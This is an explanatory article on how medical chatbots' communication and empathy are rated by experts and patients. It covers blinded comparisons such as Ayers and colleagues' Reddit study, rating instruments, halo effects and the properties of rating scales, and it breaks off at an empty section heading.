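# Evaluating the communication quality of medical chatbots with expert and patient raters

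## How a rating study of a medical chatbot works

A medical chatbot is a computer program that answers health questions in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to write text, and some of the most heavily used are general assistants. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

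A correct explanation of a lab result does a patient little good if they cannot follow it or it leaves them too frightened to book an appointment. Communication quality is how well an answer informs, involves and supports a patient and responds to what they said, as distinct from whether its medical content is correct. Researchers mostly measure it by asking physicians, patients or members of the public to score what a chatbot wrote.

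### Why exam scores do not settle the matter

Early tests of medical language models consisted largely of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, and the best models now answer nearly all of these correctly. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen models did on the official German exams of 2019 to 2024. On the questions without pictures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.6% right in the first of the two exams and 98.9% in the second, while students averaged 71% and 75%.

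Each of those questions has five options, and the score depends only on which letter the model picks, so it does not measure how clearly or kindly the model communicates. Cirkel and colleagues list open-ended writing and the communication of uncertainty among the things their test does not cover. Medical schools also do not rely on such questions alone to examine people. *The Applied Knowledge Test* (Medical Schools Council, 2023) describes a UK licensing assessment in which students must pass both a test of 200 multiple-choice questions and a separate practical exam that imitates real clinical settings.

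There is also direct evidence that a model's exam marks don't predict how well it helps people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of an illness and asked them which conditions might explain it and what kind of care to seek. Some consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description directly. People consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

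In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often failed to include it in their final answer. Exam scores on the same illnesses did not predict these problems. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The three models date from 2024 and current ones know more medicine, but an exam can't show whether the extra knowledge reaches the user.

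Researchers have turned to evaluating free-text answers and whole conversations. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) links this shift to leading models nearing or passing 90% on multiple-choice exams. A person or an automated system has to judge these free-text responses.

### From a patient's question to a score

In the usual design, researchers collect patients' questions and obtain one answer to each from a chatbot and another from a clinician. They hide who wrote each answer, shuffle the order, have several people score every answer, and compare the average scores. The best-known example is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023). They tested ChatGPT less than a month after its release, when it ran on GPT-3.5, so their numbers are out of date, but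 researchers still use the design. For example, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with physicians, using health questions from the same website, Reddit.

Ayers and colleagues took their questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone may post a medical question and moderators check the credentials of the professionals who volunteer answers. They drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, each with a different member's question and a physician's reply. They could not use messages from a hospital system because ChatGPT did not then comply with US medical privacy law, and removing personal details might have changed the questions enough to change the answers. Public posts avoided this problem, but the forum's physicians were writing to strangers, with no medical record or earlier visit to draw on, so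 their replies are a limited substitute for what a patient's own doctor would write.

Other teams write the questions themselves. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* put 61 such questions to five chatbots. This approach covers a subject in an orderly way but loses the muddled way worried people ask about it.

The researchers then collect the answers to be rated. On 22 and 23 December 2022, Ayers and colleagues pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session, so that no earlier question could influence the reply, and saved the reply. For the physician's answer, they kept the first reply on the forum. Small choices at this stage change what the raters read. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, a German comparison built on 100 questions from an online advice platform, the researchers added a line telling the chatbot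 to write as if it were a physician, which presumably changes the tone of its answers as well as making them harder to tell from a physician's. The model behind a product name also changes from month to month, so *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, which follows the CHART reporting guideline, records the exact model identifiers, test dates and prompt wording.

The researchers then blind the raters, which means hiding who or what wrote each answer so that the raters' opinions of chatbots or doctors do not affect the scores. Ayers and colleagues removed phrases that revealed the source, such as a statement that the writer is an artificial intelligence. They also labelled the two answers "response 1" and "response 2" and put them in random order so that neither source always had the advantage of coming first.

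Hiding who wrote each answer is worthwhile because raters' beliefs about the author can affect their ratings. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample and found, as Ayers and colleagues had, that readers rated the chatbot's answers higher for empathy and quality. But readers also rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. Chatbot answers presented under a physician's name received the highest empathy ratings.

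Deleting the giveaway phrases does not guarantee that blinding works. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers to real questions about medication, three evaluators with different levels of experience correctly identified the chatbot's answers in 98.6%, 100% and 100% of cases. The physicians outperformed the chatbot in that study. Ayers and colleagues do not report whether their evaluators could tell the sources apart, but guessing would often have been easy because one answer was typically four times as long as the other.

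The panel, the group of people who score the same material in a study, consisted here of five licensed clinicians from fields such as pediatrics, oncology and internal medicine. Three of them judged each exchange, for a total of 585 evaluations. Studies often divide the work this way because reading hundreds of medical answers takes hours. The German researchers split theirs into packages of ten questions for the same reason. All five clinicians were also coauthors of the article, which Ayers and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias.

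Each evaluator read the question and both answers, then completed three items (questions on a rating form). The first asked which response was better. The second asked about "the quality of information provided", from very poor to very good, and the third about "the empathy or bedside manner provided", from not empathetic to very empathetic. The second and third items each had five choices, which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 5. Because evaluators rated the two answers side by side after choosing the better one, a score of 2 for the empathy of a physician's answer may partly reflect the warmth of the chatbot's answer next to it.

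Last, they averaged the three scores for each answer and compared the two sets of averages:

| | Chatbot | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean quality (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Answers averaging "good" or better | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Mean empathy (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Answers averaging "empathetic" or better | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean length in words | 211 | 52 |

On the first item, evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. The empathy percentages are shares of answers rather than evaluations. An answer counted as empathetic if its three scores averaged at least 4, as they did for 88 of the chatbot's 195 answers (45.1%) and 9 of the physicians'. More than half of the chatbot's answers therefore fell short of "empathetic", although about ten times as many of its answers as the physicians' met the threshold.

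The margin of error should also be slightly wider. Ayers and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 75.0% to 81.8% for the preference, about what one would calculate if all 585 judgements were independent. They were not, because three evaluators judged each of the 195 exchanges. Counting only the exchanges as independent would widen the interval to roughly 73% to 84%, which is still well above 50%.

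### Reliability and validity

An average score doesn't show how far the raters agreed. The physician's reply to a forum question from someone who had swallowed a toothpick received a mean empathy score of 2.00. Three clinicians would produce that mean if they each chose 2, or if two saw no empathy and chose 1 while the third found the reply empathetic and chose 4.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when repeated. Rating studies are usually concerned with inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different raters give the same material the same or similarly ordered scores. Statisticians measure it with coefficients such as the intraclass correlation. Ayers and colleagues give no such coefficient. They argue that empathy, like a figure skating performance, has no correct score to check against, so they treat the mean score as the consensus and the spread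 of scores as disagreement. That is a fair defence of averaging, but readers still can't tell whether three other clinicians would have ranked the answers similarly. The overall gap between chatbot and physicians is wide, and a different set of raters found it again, so it probably doesn't depend on who the raters were, though the score of any single answer might.

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A panel's ratings can be perfectly reliable and still have very little validity. Suppose a patient writes that she has found a lump and is terrified of cancer. One reply, 40 words long, acknowledges her fear, tells her that most such lumps are harmless and says whom to call in the morning. The other gives 200 words of courteous general information about lumps and never mentions her fear. Three raters, pressed for time, all take length as a sign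 of care, and each gives the short reply a 2 for empathy and the long one a 4. They agree completely, but their scores reflect length rather than empathy. Adding thirty raters with the same habit would make the average score more precise but no more valid as a measure of empathy.

The example is invented, but Ayers and colleagues concede that their evaluators may have mistaken the chatbot's extra length for empathy, and that the two five-point items had not been piloted or validated beforehand. In one of their published samples, a runner had hit their head on a metal bar, and the physician simply listed the symptoms that should send a person to the emergency room. The panel rated that list higher for quality than the chatbot's answer, 4.67 against 4.33, yet all three evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer, which scored twice as high for empathy, so their preference reflected something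 other than the quality of the information. Across the whole sample, quality and empathy scores were positively correlated, at 0.59 for the physicians' answers and 0.32 for the chatbot's. The ratings can't be used to tell whether this is because doctors who are careful with the facts are also more considerate of the patient, or because an evaluator's overall impression of an answer influenced both scores.

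Even a well-run blinded comparison leaves three questions open. The first is what the raters measured when they scored "empathy or bedside manner", a phrase each of them had to interpret alone. The second is how consistently they measured it, and whether another panel would have done the same. The third is whether it matters to patients. Nobody asked the 195 people who had posted on the forum which answer they would have preferred, or checked what they did next, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that patients may judge empathy differently from clinicians. Newer studies have the same gap. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* scored five chatbots for accuracy, empathy and readability, but states in its conclusion that the findings do not establish whether users would understand the answers or whether the advice would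 work.

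## What "communication quality" covers

Researchers who study doctors have long lacked a settled definition of good communication. *Enhancing medical students' communication skills*, an account of a university training course, cites a review of 26 studies that found little consistency in how researchers defined communication skills. In many cases, the measure did not capture what the training was supposed to improve.

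### The parts of a medical conversation

Medical educators now work from heavily overlapping lists of what communication involves. In 2001, representatives of leading medical education and professional organisations published the Kalamazoo Consensus Statement, which divides a consultation into seven tasks: building the relationship, opening the discussion, gathering information, understanding the patient's perspective, sharing information, agreeing on problems and plans, and closing. The communication researchers de Haes and Bensing have a model with six functions. *Understanding patients' satisfaction with physician assistant/associate encounters through communication experiences* applies this model to hospital visits in England. The Kalamazoo list does not separately name two of the six functions, responding to emotions and helping patients to manage their illness and treatment.

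A man might tell a doctor or a chatbot that he has seen blood in his stool for two weeks and that his father died of bowel cancer. Gathering information means asking about whatever the advice depends on, such as his age, his medicines and whether he has lost weight, and asking what he thinks is wrong. Explaining means telling him what usually causes such bleeding and why a doctor would still want to rule out cancer. Checking his understanding might mean asking him to say in his own words what he will do if the bleeding gets heavier. Responding to emotion would include acknowledging his father's death. Involving him in the decision means describing the possible tests and asking which he would accept.

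Structuring is how the doctor orders and paces the consultation. The doctor asks urgent questions before general ones and lets the patient know what will happen next. At the end, the doctor sums up, checks that the patient has understood, and makes sure they have dealt with the reason for the visit. *Finding common ground* describes the Kalamazoo task of closing this way.

A doctor could do all of these things well and still be wrong, for instance by telling a patient kindly and clearly that he has piles and need not see anyone. Some rating forms therefore score accuracy separately. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), the preprint that introduced Google's medical interviewing system AMIE, includes a form with separate five-point items for explaining information accurately, clearly, comprehensively, professionally and with structure. The lowest point for accuracy is giving inaccurate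 information, and the lowest for clarity is using jargon, so a specialist can give the same explanation a 5 for clarity and a 1 for accuracy. Ayers and colleagues used a single item for "the quality of information provided", so a reader can't tell from a score of 3 whether the evaluator found the answer wrong, incomplete or hard to follow.

Readability is narrower than clarity, and researchers usually compute it with a formula instead of using raters. The Flesch Reading Ease score, for example, starts from a fixed number and subtracts points for long sentences and words with many syllables. Most text scores between 0 (very hard) and 100 (very easy). "The scan shows a cold nodule" scores 102, but few patients would know that a cold nodule is a lump in the thyroid that takes up little of the radioactive tracer, or that a minority of such lumps are cancerous.

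### Instruments borrowed from medicine

Instead of writing their own items, some teams take them from forms that medicine already uses to teach, examine or select doctors. Six of these come up repeatedly:

| Instrument | Original use | Sample item | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARE measure | Patients judge a doctor's empathy after a visit | Letting you tell your "story" | 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) |
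| Kalamazoo consensus items | Teachers plan and assess communication training | Understands the patient's perspective | Depends on the form |
| PACES | Examiners test physicians' history-taking | How empathic was the doctor? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) |
| GMC patient questionnaire | Patients give feedback on their doctor | Involving you in decisions about your treatment | Poor to very good |
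| PCCBP | A literature review sums up good practice | Responding to emotions | Very poor to excellent |
| IC-MD | A medical school chooses its students | Sensitivity | 1 (very problematic) to 7 (outstanding) |

The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure dates from 2004. *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* explains that patients score ten aspects of a consultation, for a total between 10 and 50, and may mark an aspect as not applicable. *Determinants of patient enablement at primary health care centres in central Ethiopia* lists the aspects, which include putting the patient at ease, listening, showing compassion, explaining things, helping the patient take control and involving them in decisions. "Empathy" in the CARE measure therefore covers most of what the Kalamazoo group called communication, but someone answering one question about how empathetic a reply is may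 think only of compassion.

PACES, the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills, is an exam that the UK's Royal College of Physicians uses to assess history-taking skills, according to *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025). The patient questionnaire comes from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors. Its items cover the patient's own experience, including whether they would be "completely happy to see this doctor again". For PCCBP, or patient-centred communication best practice, the AMIE team turned the recommendations of a narrative literature review into rating items.

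*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the AMIE study, used all three and divided the items by what each kind of rater could judge. Actors playing patients filled in the whole GMC questionnaire, the PACES items on the patient's concerns and welfare, and a yes-or-no PCCBP checklist about the doctor-patient relationship. Specialist physicians filled in all the PACES and PCCBP items, including whether the doctor had taken the family history systematically, which a patient has little way of knowing.

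The forms have stayed in use, sometimes with small changes of wording. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) changed the PACES item to "how empathic was the AI?" Scoring items separately can also show differences that an overall score would hide. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), patient actors gave AMIE and primary care physicians similar scores for politeness (0.89 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1), putting them at ease (0.84 and 0.82) and listening (0.87 each), but gave AMIE 0.91 and the physicians 0.81 for assessing their condition.

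Single items that researchers write themselves are much more common in the chatbot literature. One systematic review of 15 studies of chatbot empathy found that 14 used unvalidated measures. A single item is quick to rate, which matters when busy clinicians have hundreds of answers to read, but people mean different things by "empathy". *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* cites earlier research in which lay people tended to define a doctor's empathy by the quality of the whole relationship, while physicians put more weight on their own emotional experience.

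Borrowing a validated form provides sound wording, but researchers still need to show that the form works in its new use. The evidence behind CARE comes from patients scoring doctors they had just talked to. A stranger reading one written answer to someone else's question can't tell whether the writer let the patient tell their story, and would have to guess or mark the item as not applicable.

Two other instruments often used in chatbot studies were not designed for conversation. DISCERN is a set of 16 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, for judging written information about treatments, including whether the text names its sources, mentions uncertainty and describes the risks of each option. The Global Quality Score (GQS), which health researchers devised for websites, is a single five-point score that combines the quality of the information, how well the text flows and how useful it would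 be to patients. A leaflet could get the top score on both without responding to anything a particular patient had said. DISCERN has one question about support for shared decision-making, but a leaflet can satisfy it by suggesting that readers talk to their family and doctor.

### Thirteen elements of a written answer

Researchers can score the things in an answer that might make it seem empathetic, instead of asking people how empathetic it is. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* did this with 65 of the 195 questions that Ayers and colleagues used. Eleven trained undergraduates, who did not know that a chatbot had written any of the answers, coded 13 verbal elements from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). Five or six of them coded each answer. The last column of the table gives the gap between chatbot and physicians in standard deviations, where 0.8 or more counts as large.

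| Element | Chatbot | Physicians | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
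| Validates emotion or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Praises the patient for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |

The elements most people would first associate with empathy, such as validating feelings and offering reassurance, are in the lower half of the table. The chatbot's answers had more of them, but only in moderate amounts. Its answers stood out most for seeming unhurried, addressing details from the question, giving the patient next steps and being well organized. All of this fits in a two-hundred-word answer but mostly not in a fifty-word forum reply.

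The researchers also grouped coded elements that tended to occur together and checked how well the groups predicted the empathy scores that online participants had given. The groups accounted for 62% of the variation in scores for the physicians' answers, but only 22% for the chatbot's. One group of relationship-oriented elements, including validation, reassurance and active listening, predicted higher scores for both. So a validating sentence set a physician's answer apart from other physicians' answers, while most of the differences in the chatbot's scores came from qualities outside the 13 elements or from noise in the ratings.

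The researchers excluded 12 of the original 195 answers because they asked the patient for more information, which implies that the conversation continued. This removed information gathering from the sample before coding began. Checking understanding, another part of communication, could hardly occur in a single reply.

### A doctor's standard applied to a chatbot

A chatbot can show these skills over a whole conversation. Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, looked for them in transcripts from the experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public acted out a written illness scenario and asked a language model for help. They took the longest conversations from two scenarios, four for each of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). Two experts rated all twelve without knowing which model had produced each one.

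Their instrument was IC-MD, short for Interactional Competencies – Medical Doctors, which Heidelberg University's medical faculty has used since 2023 to admit some of its students, as Schütte, Teichert and colleagues (2025) report in *Interactional competencies in medical student admission at the Medical Faculty Heidelberg*. Fleck, Amelung and colleagues (2024), in *Interactional competencies in medical student admission*, explain that they adapted it from a scale for observing parents and other caregivers with children. Trained raters watch videos of applicants with simulated patients and give four scores:

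- Sensitivity: recognising the patient's emotions and responding with compassion.
- Structuring: getting the necessary information efficiently and giving the patient what they need to know.
- Non-intrusiveness: encouraging helpful changes while respecting the patient's autonomy.
- Non-hostility: controlling one's own negative emotions so that they don't spoil the conversation.

When Fleck and colleagues tried the procedure on 70 first-semester students, the total score correlated at 0.57 with the simulated patients' view of the encounter and at 0.01 with an aptitude test for medical studies. This supports treating communication as separate from academic ability. To adapt the procedure to text, Amelung and colleagues dropped everything non-verbal and replaced the seven-point scale with three ratings, minus, neutral zero and plus.

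The models did best on non-hostility and worst on structuring. GPT-4o earned a plus for non-hostility in all four of its conversations, but neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3 earned one for structuring in any conversation. In one transcript, a user described months of abdominal pain and recent vomiting. The model first suggested that the symptoms would probably pass, then called them a cause for concern without explaining the change. The user asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day, and both times the model answered that it could find no information about urgency. A doctor who structured the conversation well would have asked about the pain before offering an opinion, and would not have left the user to judge alone how serious it was.

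The good result for non-hostility partly follows from the scoring rules. Language models don't lose their temper, so the raters gave a plus in almost every case. When a model failed to answer an obvious question or kept sending the user elsewhere, they lowered the score only to neutral. The evidence of weak structuring comes from a small and unusual sample, since the longest conversations may well be the ones in which users had to keep asking. The choice of scenario could also matter, because Amelung and colleagues used only two. Fleck and colleagues found that students' scores depended more on how a student handled a particular scenario than on the student's general level, and calculated that a dependable average would require twelve scenarios.

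The raters agreed fairly well at first. Kendall's tau, which reaches 1 when two people put everything in the same order, averaged 0.75 across the four scores. It was lowest for non-hostility, at 0.58. One cause was a missing reply, which one rater took for a technical fault and the other for hostile behaviour. A published transcript includes such a missing reply. A user with pain after large meals agreed to try eating less, the model returned nothing, and the user then asked whether to see a GP.

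Both readings are reasonable, because the raters were answering different questions. IC-MD is meant to predict what sort of doctor an applicant will become. An applicant's silence in front of a patient is evidence about the applicant, but a blank message from a server is no evidence of ill will. The score might instead describe what the patient receives, and a frightened person who gets no reply is left without help, whatever the cause. The raters settled on a rule closer to this second reading, under which a model would lose its plus if it failed to answer an obvious and important question "for any reason". Someone testing a chatbot before release would probably want the fault rate and the quality of the replies reported separately.

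The same uncertainty affects the other scores. A sensitive doctor asks the patient to come back if things get worse, while a chatbot should send them to someone who can examine them. Users also behave differently with a machine. Amelung and colleagues saw people type single words or change the subject without explanation, which would be rude to a doctor. The researchers also cite earlier work in which some people were offended when a machine pretended to have emotions. They would rather models put alarming information into context than produce more apologies and condolences.

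Gu and Wang (2026), in *Developing a Service Quality Index System for AI Health Care Chatbots*, took nearly the opposite approach. They adapted SERVQUAL, a general framework for judging services, by replacing its "empathy" dimension with "human-likeness", arguing that users want a chatbot to have a name, a voice and the ability to notice how they feel. The 20 experts they consulted gave human-likeness a weight of 0.187, below assurance (0.239) and reliability (0.237). Those experts came from hospitals, universities and health commissions, so the weights reflect a professional view of what users want. A friendly voice would also raise a chatbot's score on this measure even if the chatbot asked no useful questions.

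A doctor's standard seems most useful where it covers something a patient needs from anyone giving medical advice, such as relevant questions and a clear statement of urgency, and least useful where it measures self-control or goodwill. The poor structuring seen in 2024's general-purpose models can be improved. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) built a consultation system on GPT-5 and compared it with 17 practising audiologists in 58 simulated cases. Blinded raters gave it 4.34 out of 5 for history-taking and clinical reasoning, against 3.11 for the audiologists, and 4.23 against 2.70 for communication. However, the system's 19 rules of conduct came from practice consultations that an automated evaluator had marked on the same 21-item rubric the raters used. The audiologists had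 no such preparation, so some of the gap may be due to the system being fitted to the rubric.

### Quality and empathy as separate scores

Most rating forms have one item for quality and another for empathy, which assumes that the two scores measure different things. A halo effect, in which an overall impression of a person or text colours judgements about its particular qualities, would make the scores overlap. Participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* scored answers for empathy, quality, trust, general goodness and how much they would like a doctor to reply that way, and all five scores followed the same pattern. The same chatbot answers averaged 3.94 for quality of information when readers believed that a chatbot had written them and 4.19 when they believed that a physician had.

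Even established instruments do not reliably distinguish one communication quality from another. In *Assessing medical student empathy in a family medicine clinical test* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2015), simulated patients scored 158 medical students on the CARE measure, and its ten items formed a single dimension. Fleck and colleagues rely on the total IC-MD score because its four subscales are correlated.

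One remedy is to have different people score each quality, so that a rater's impression on one item can't influence their score on another. Pfeiffer-Grötz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists*, using ten common dental questions. ChatGPT, running on the old GPT-3.5, and three dentists with different levels of experience each answered every question in four short sentences. Thirty other dentists scored the answers for professional quality and 50 patients scored them for empathy, without knowing who had written them. The two sets of scores still had a Spearman correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of the answers.

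A halo effect within a single rater cannot explain that correlation. Patients may still have read kindness into an answer because it was clear and well organised, which is the explanation Pfeiffer-Grötz and colleagues favour. But much of the correlation comes from the gap between ChatGPT's scores and the dentists'. ChatGPT's ten answers averaged 3.50 for quality and 3.23 for empathy, while the dentists' thirty averaged about 2.2 for both. On a graph of quality against empathy, ChatGPT's answers cluster at the upper right and the dentists' at the lower left, so a line through both clusters slopes upwards even if quality and empathy are unrelated within each one.

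The mean scores published for each answer show how much this matters. The Pearson correlation across all 40 answers is 0.82. It would still be 0.50 if the averages and spread of scores were the same but quality and empathy were unrelated within each cluster. Among ChatGPT's answers alone the correlation is −0.15, though ten answers that all scored well are weak evidence. Among the dentists' answers it is 0.71, but differences between writers inflate that figure too, though less, because the most experienced dentist scored lowest on both counts. Within each dentist's own ten answers, the correlations are 0.86, 0.58 and 0.38, from the least to the most experienced. Some connection between quality and empathy therefore remains, but its strength varies a good deal between writers.

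The scores are also less independent than they look. Pfeiffer-Grötz and colleagues describe them in some places as ratings on a four-point scale and in others as rankings, and the numbers fit rankings. The ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10. The four quality scores for each question add up to within 0.04 of that, and the empathy scores to between 9.8 and 10. If they are rankings, ChatGPT's 3.50 means that its answers usually came first, which could happen whether all four answers were good or all four were poor. The dentists would also have had to share the lower places each time ChatGPT came first, on both quality and empathy, which would have widened the distance between the two clusters.

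The same answer could receive very different scores for quality and empathy. On whether smoking affects oral health, the most experienced dentist's answer came second for quality, with 2.53, and last for empathy, with 1.24. The same dentist's answer to a patient afraid of having a filling scored only 1.80 for quality but 2.64 for empathy, the highest empathy score of the three dentists.

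## Rating scales: five points, 0 to 100, preferences and checklists

Raters of medical chatbots usually pick a point on a short scale, give a number on a longer one, choose between two answers or work through a checklist. The method limits the conclusions the results can support, so it matters whether the raters in the dental study scored the answers or ranked them.

### Five-point scales

On a five-point item, raters choose one of five ordered answers, guided by anchors, which describe what a point means. In *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, every point had a label: "not empathetic", "slightly empathetic", "moderately empathetic", "empathetic" and "very empathetic". The researchers also told raters to judge whether a reader would feel understood, respected and supported, and to ignore medical accuracy. Other forms label only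 the ends. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, a 1 meant that the AI did not check the patient's understanding and a 5 meant that it confirmed it, so each rater had to decide what a 3 meant.

Anchors vary enough between studies that the same number can mean different things. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 comparisons of chatbots with clinicians, nine of which used five-point scales for empathy. One of these scales ran from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic" and another from "very unsympathetic" to "very sympathetic". A businesslike reply, neither warm nor rude, should score 1 on the first scale but about 3 on the second.

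On a five-point scale, a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Anyone who averages the ratings assumes the steps are equal. Statisticians call a scale ordinal if only the order of its points has meaning, and interval if the steps are also equal.

Unequal steps between the points on a scale can change which answer wins. Suppose three raters give answer A scores of 4, 4 and 4, and answer B scores of 5, 5 and 3. B has the higher average, 4.33 against 4.00. But if the raters see the step from "moderately empathetic" to "empathetic" as three times as large as the step from "empathetic" to "very empathetic", the labels are worth something like 3, 6 and 7, and A wins by 6.00 to 5.67. Researchers can check for this by counting the ratings at each point. If one source has the larger share of ratings at 2 or above, at 3 or above, and so on up the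 scale, its average will be higher however the steps are spaced.

When most answers score near the top of a scale, known as a ceiling effect, the scale can't separate good answers from very good ones. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* estimated the probability that an answer would score at least 4 in each of 11 areas. All five language models had a probability above 0.9 in every area, and the study could not distinguish their performance. Clinicians were also close to the top for contextual relevance.

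Scores can cluster at the top of a scale even when it adds up several items. On the ten-item CARE measure, nurses in one study averaged 46 out of 50, and 48% of them got a perfect score. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) compares these figures with those for a chatbot that talks to smokers about quitting. The chatbot averaged 42, and 11% of its users gave it a perfect score. Different people rated the nurses and the chatbot, so the four-point gap is only a rough guide. The gap is probably too small, because patients who thought a nurse deserved more than 50 could not record that.

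Raters do not always make good use of five points, so adding more may not help. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate answers to patients' questions on scales from "disagree" to "agree". The researchers then merged "partially agree" with "agree" and "partially disagree" with "disagree", because the finer distinctions made the ratings more variable without adding anything useful.

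### Scores from 0 to 100

The 0 to 100 scale comes from the visual analogue scale, a line with a label at each end. The respondent marks a point on the line, and the researcher measures its distance from one end. *Exploring the origin and conceptual framework of the EQ VAS* (Chuang, Kind and colleagues, 2025) traces the method from experiments on the perception of light, sound and heat to measures of pain and mood, which became widespread in the 1960s. By the 1970s, researchers were also using it to ask how good or bad different states of health would be.

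The EQ VAS, part of a widely used health questionnaire, is a vertical scale, drawn like a thermometer, on which people rate their own health that day. It is 20 centimetres long and marked at every whole number from 0, the worst imaginable health, to 100, the best. Its designers originally included it as a warm-up for a task in which people put values on hypothetical states of health. Respondents used to draw a line from a box to the scale. Since 2009 they have written a number in the box, which is a different task from judging a distance by eye.

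Few studies seem to have had people score a medical chatbot's communication from 0 to 100. Howcroft and colleagues found none among their 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. The longest scales, used in two of those studies, ran from 0 or 1 to 10. Most scores out of 100 in this field are rescaled averages or percentages of checklist points. The evidence on how people use a true 0 to 100 scale therefore comes mainly from ratings of health, mood and services, and physicians rating chatbot answers may use the scale differently.

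On a screen, respondents either drag a slider or type a number. YouGov, the polling company, notes that sliders hold attention better but can be awkward with a mouse, while typing takes more effort. It also warns that the two methods may not produce comparable answers. Tick marks and labels along a slider can influence where people stop. Using a slider instead of an ordinary short scale seems to make little difference. *Slider versus Likert scales* assigned people to one format or the other for repeated reports on their mood and emotions, and found no significant difference in reliability or in how well the answers predicted related measures. Reports on the short scale contained somewhat more random error from one occasion to the next.

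**Heaping.** People who have 101 numbers to choose from use few of them. *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life* (Shmueli, 2005) analysed more than 4,500 interviews in which Israelis aged 45 to 75 rated their own health by saying a number from a card marked in single units. 89% of the answers ended in 0, 9% in 5, and 2% in any other digit, so most respondents were in effect using an 11-point scale. *Assessing the health of the general population in England* found the same clustering on tens and, to a lesser extent, fives in two versions of the EQ VAS, one numbered every ten points and the other every five.

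Shmueli doubts that this is simply rounding, because the clustering was stronger in some parts of the scale than in others. Of the scores from 41 to 50, 98% were exactly 50, while people who gave scores above 90 were more willing to choose numbers such as 95 or 92. Shmueli suggests that people first decide whether their health is better or worse than some reference state that they call 50, which is both the midpoint and the usual pass mark in Israeli schools. If that reference state differs between people, the same score may represent different states of health. Physicians who learned different pass marks at medical school might similarly use them as reference points when rating a chatbot.

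*Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation* found that 70% of the studies it reviewed used a scale from 0 to 100, but they labelled the ends differently. The most common labels were the worst and best imaginable health. Others used death and perfect health, and one study reversed the direction, so that 0 meant no problems. In interviews that Chuang and colleagues review, people found "the best imaginable health" hard to picture or thought it unattainable, so they avoided the top of the scale. Labelling the top "the best imaginable reply" would probably have the same effect on a panel judging chatbots. Sample replies scored at roughly 20, 50 and 80 would give the panel something definite to compare with.

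### Do finer steps add information?

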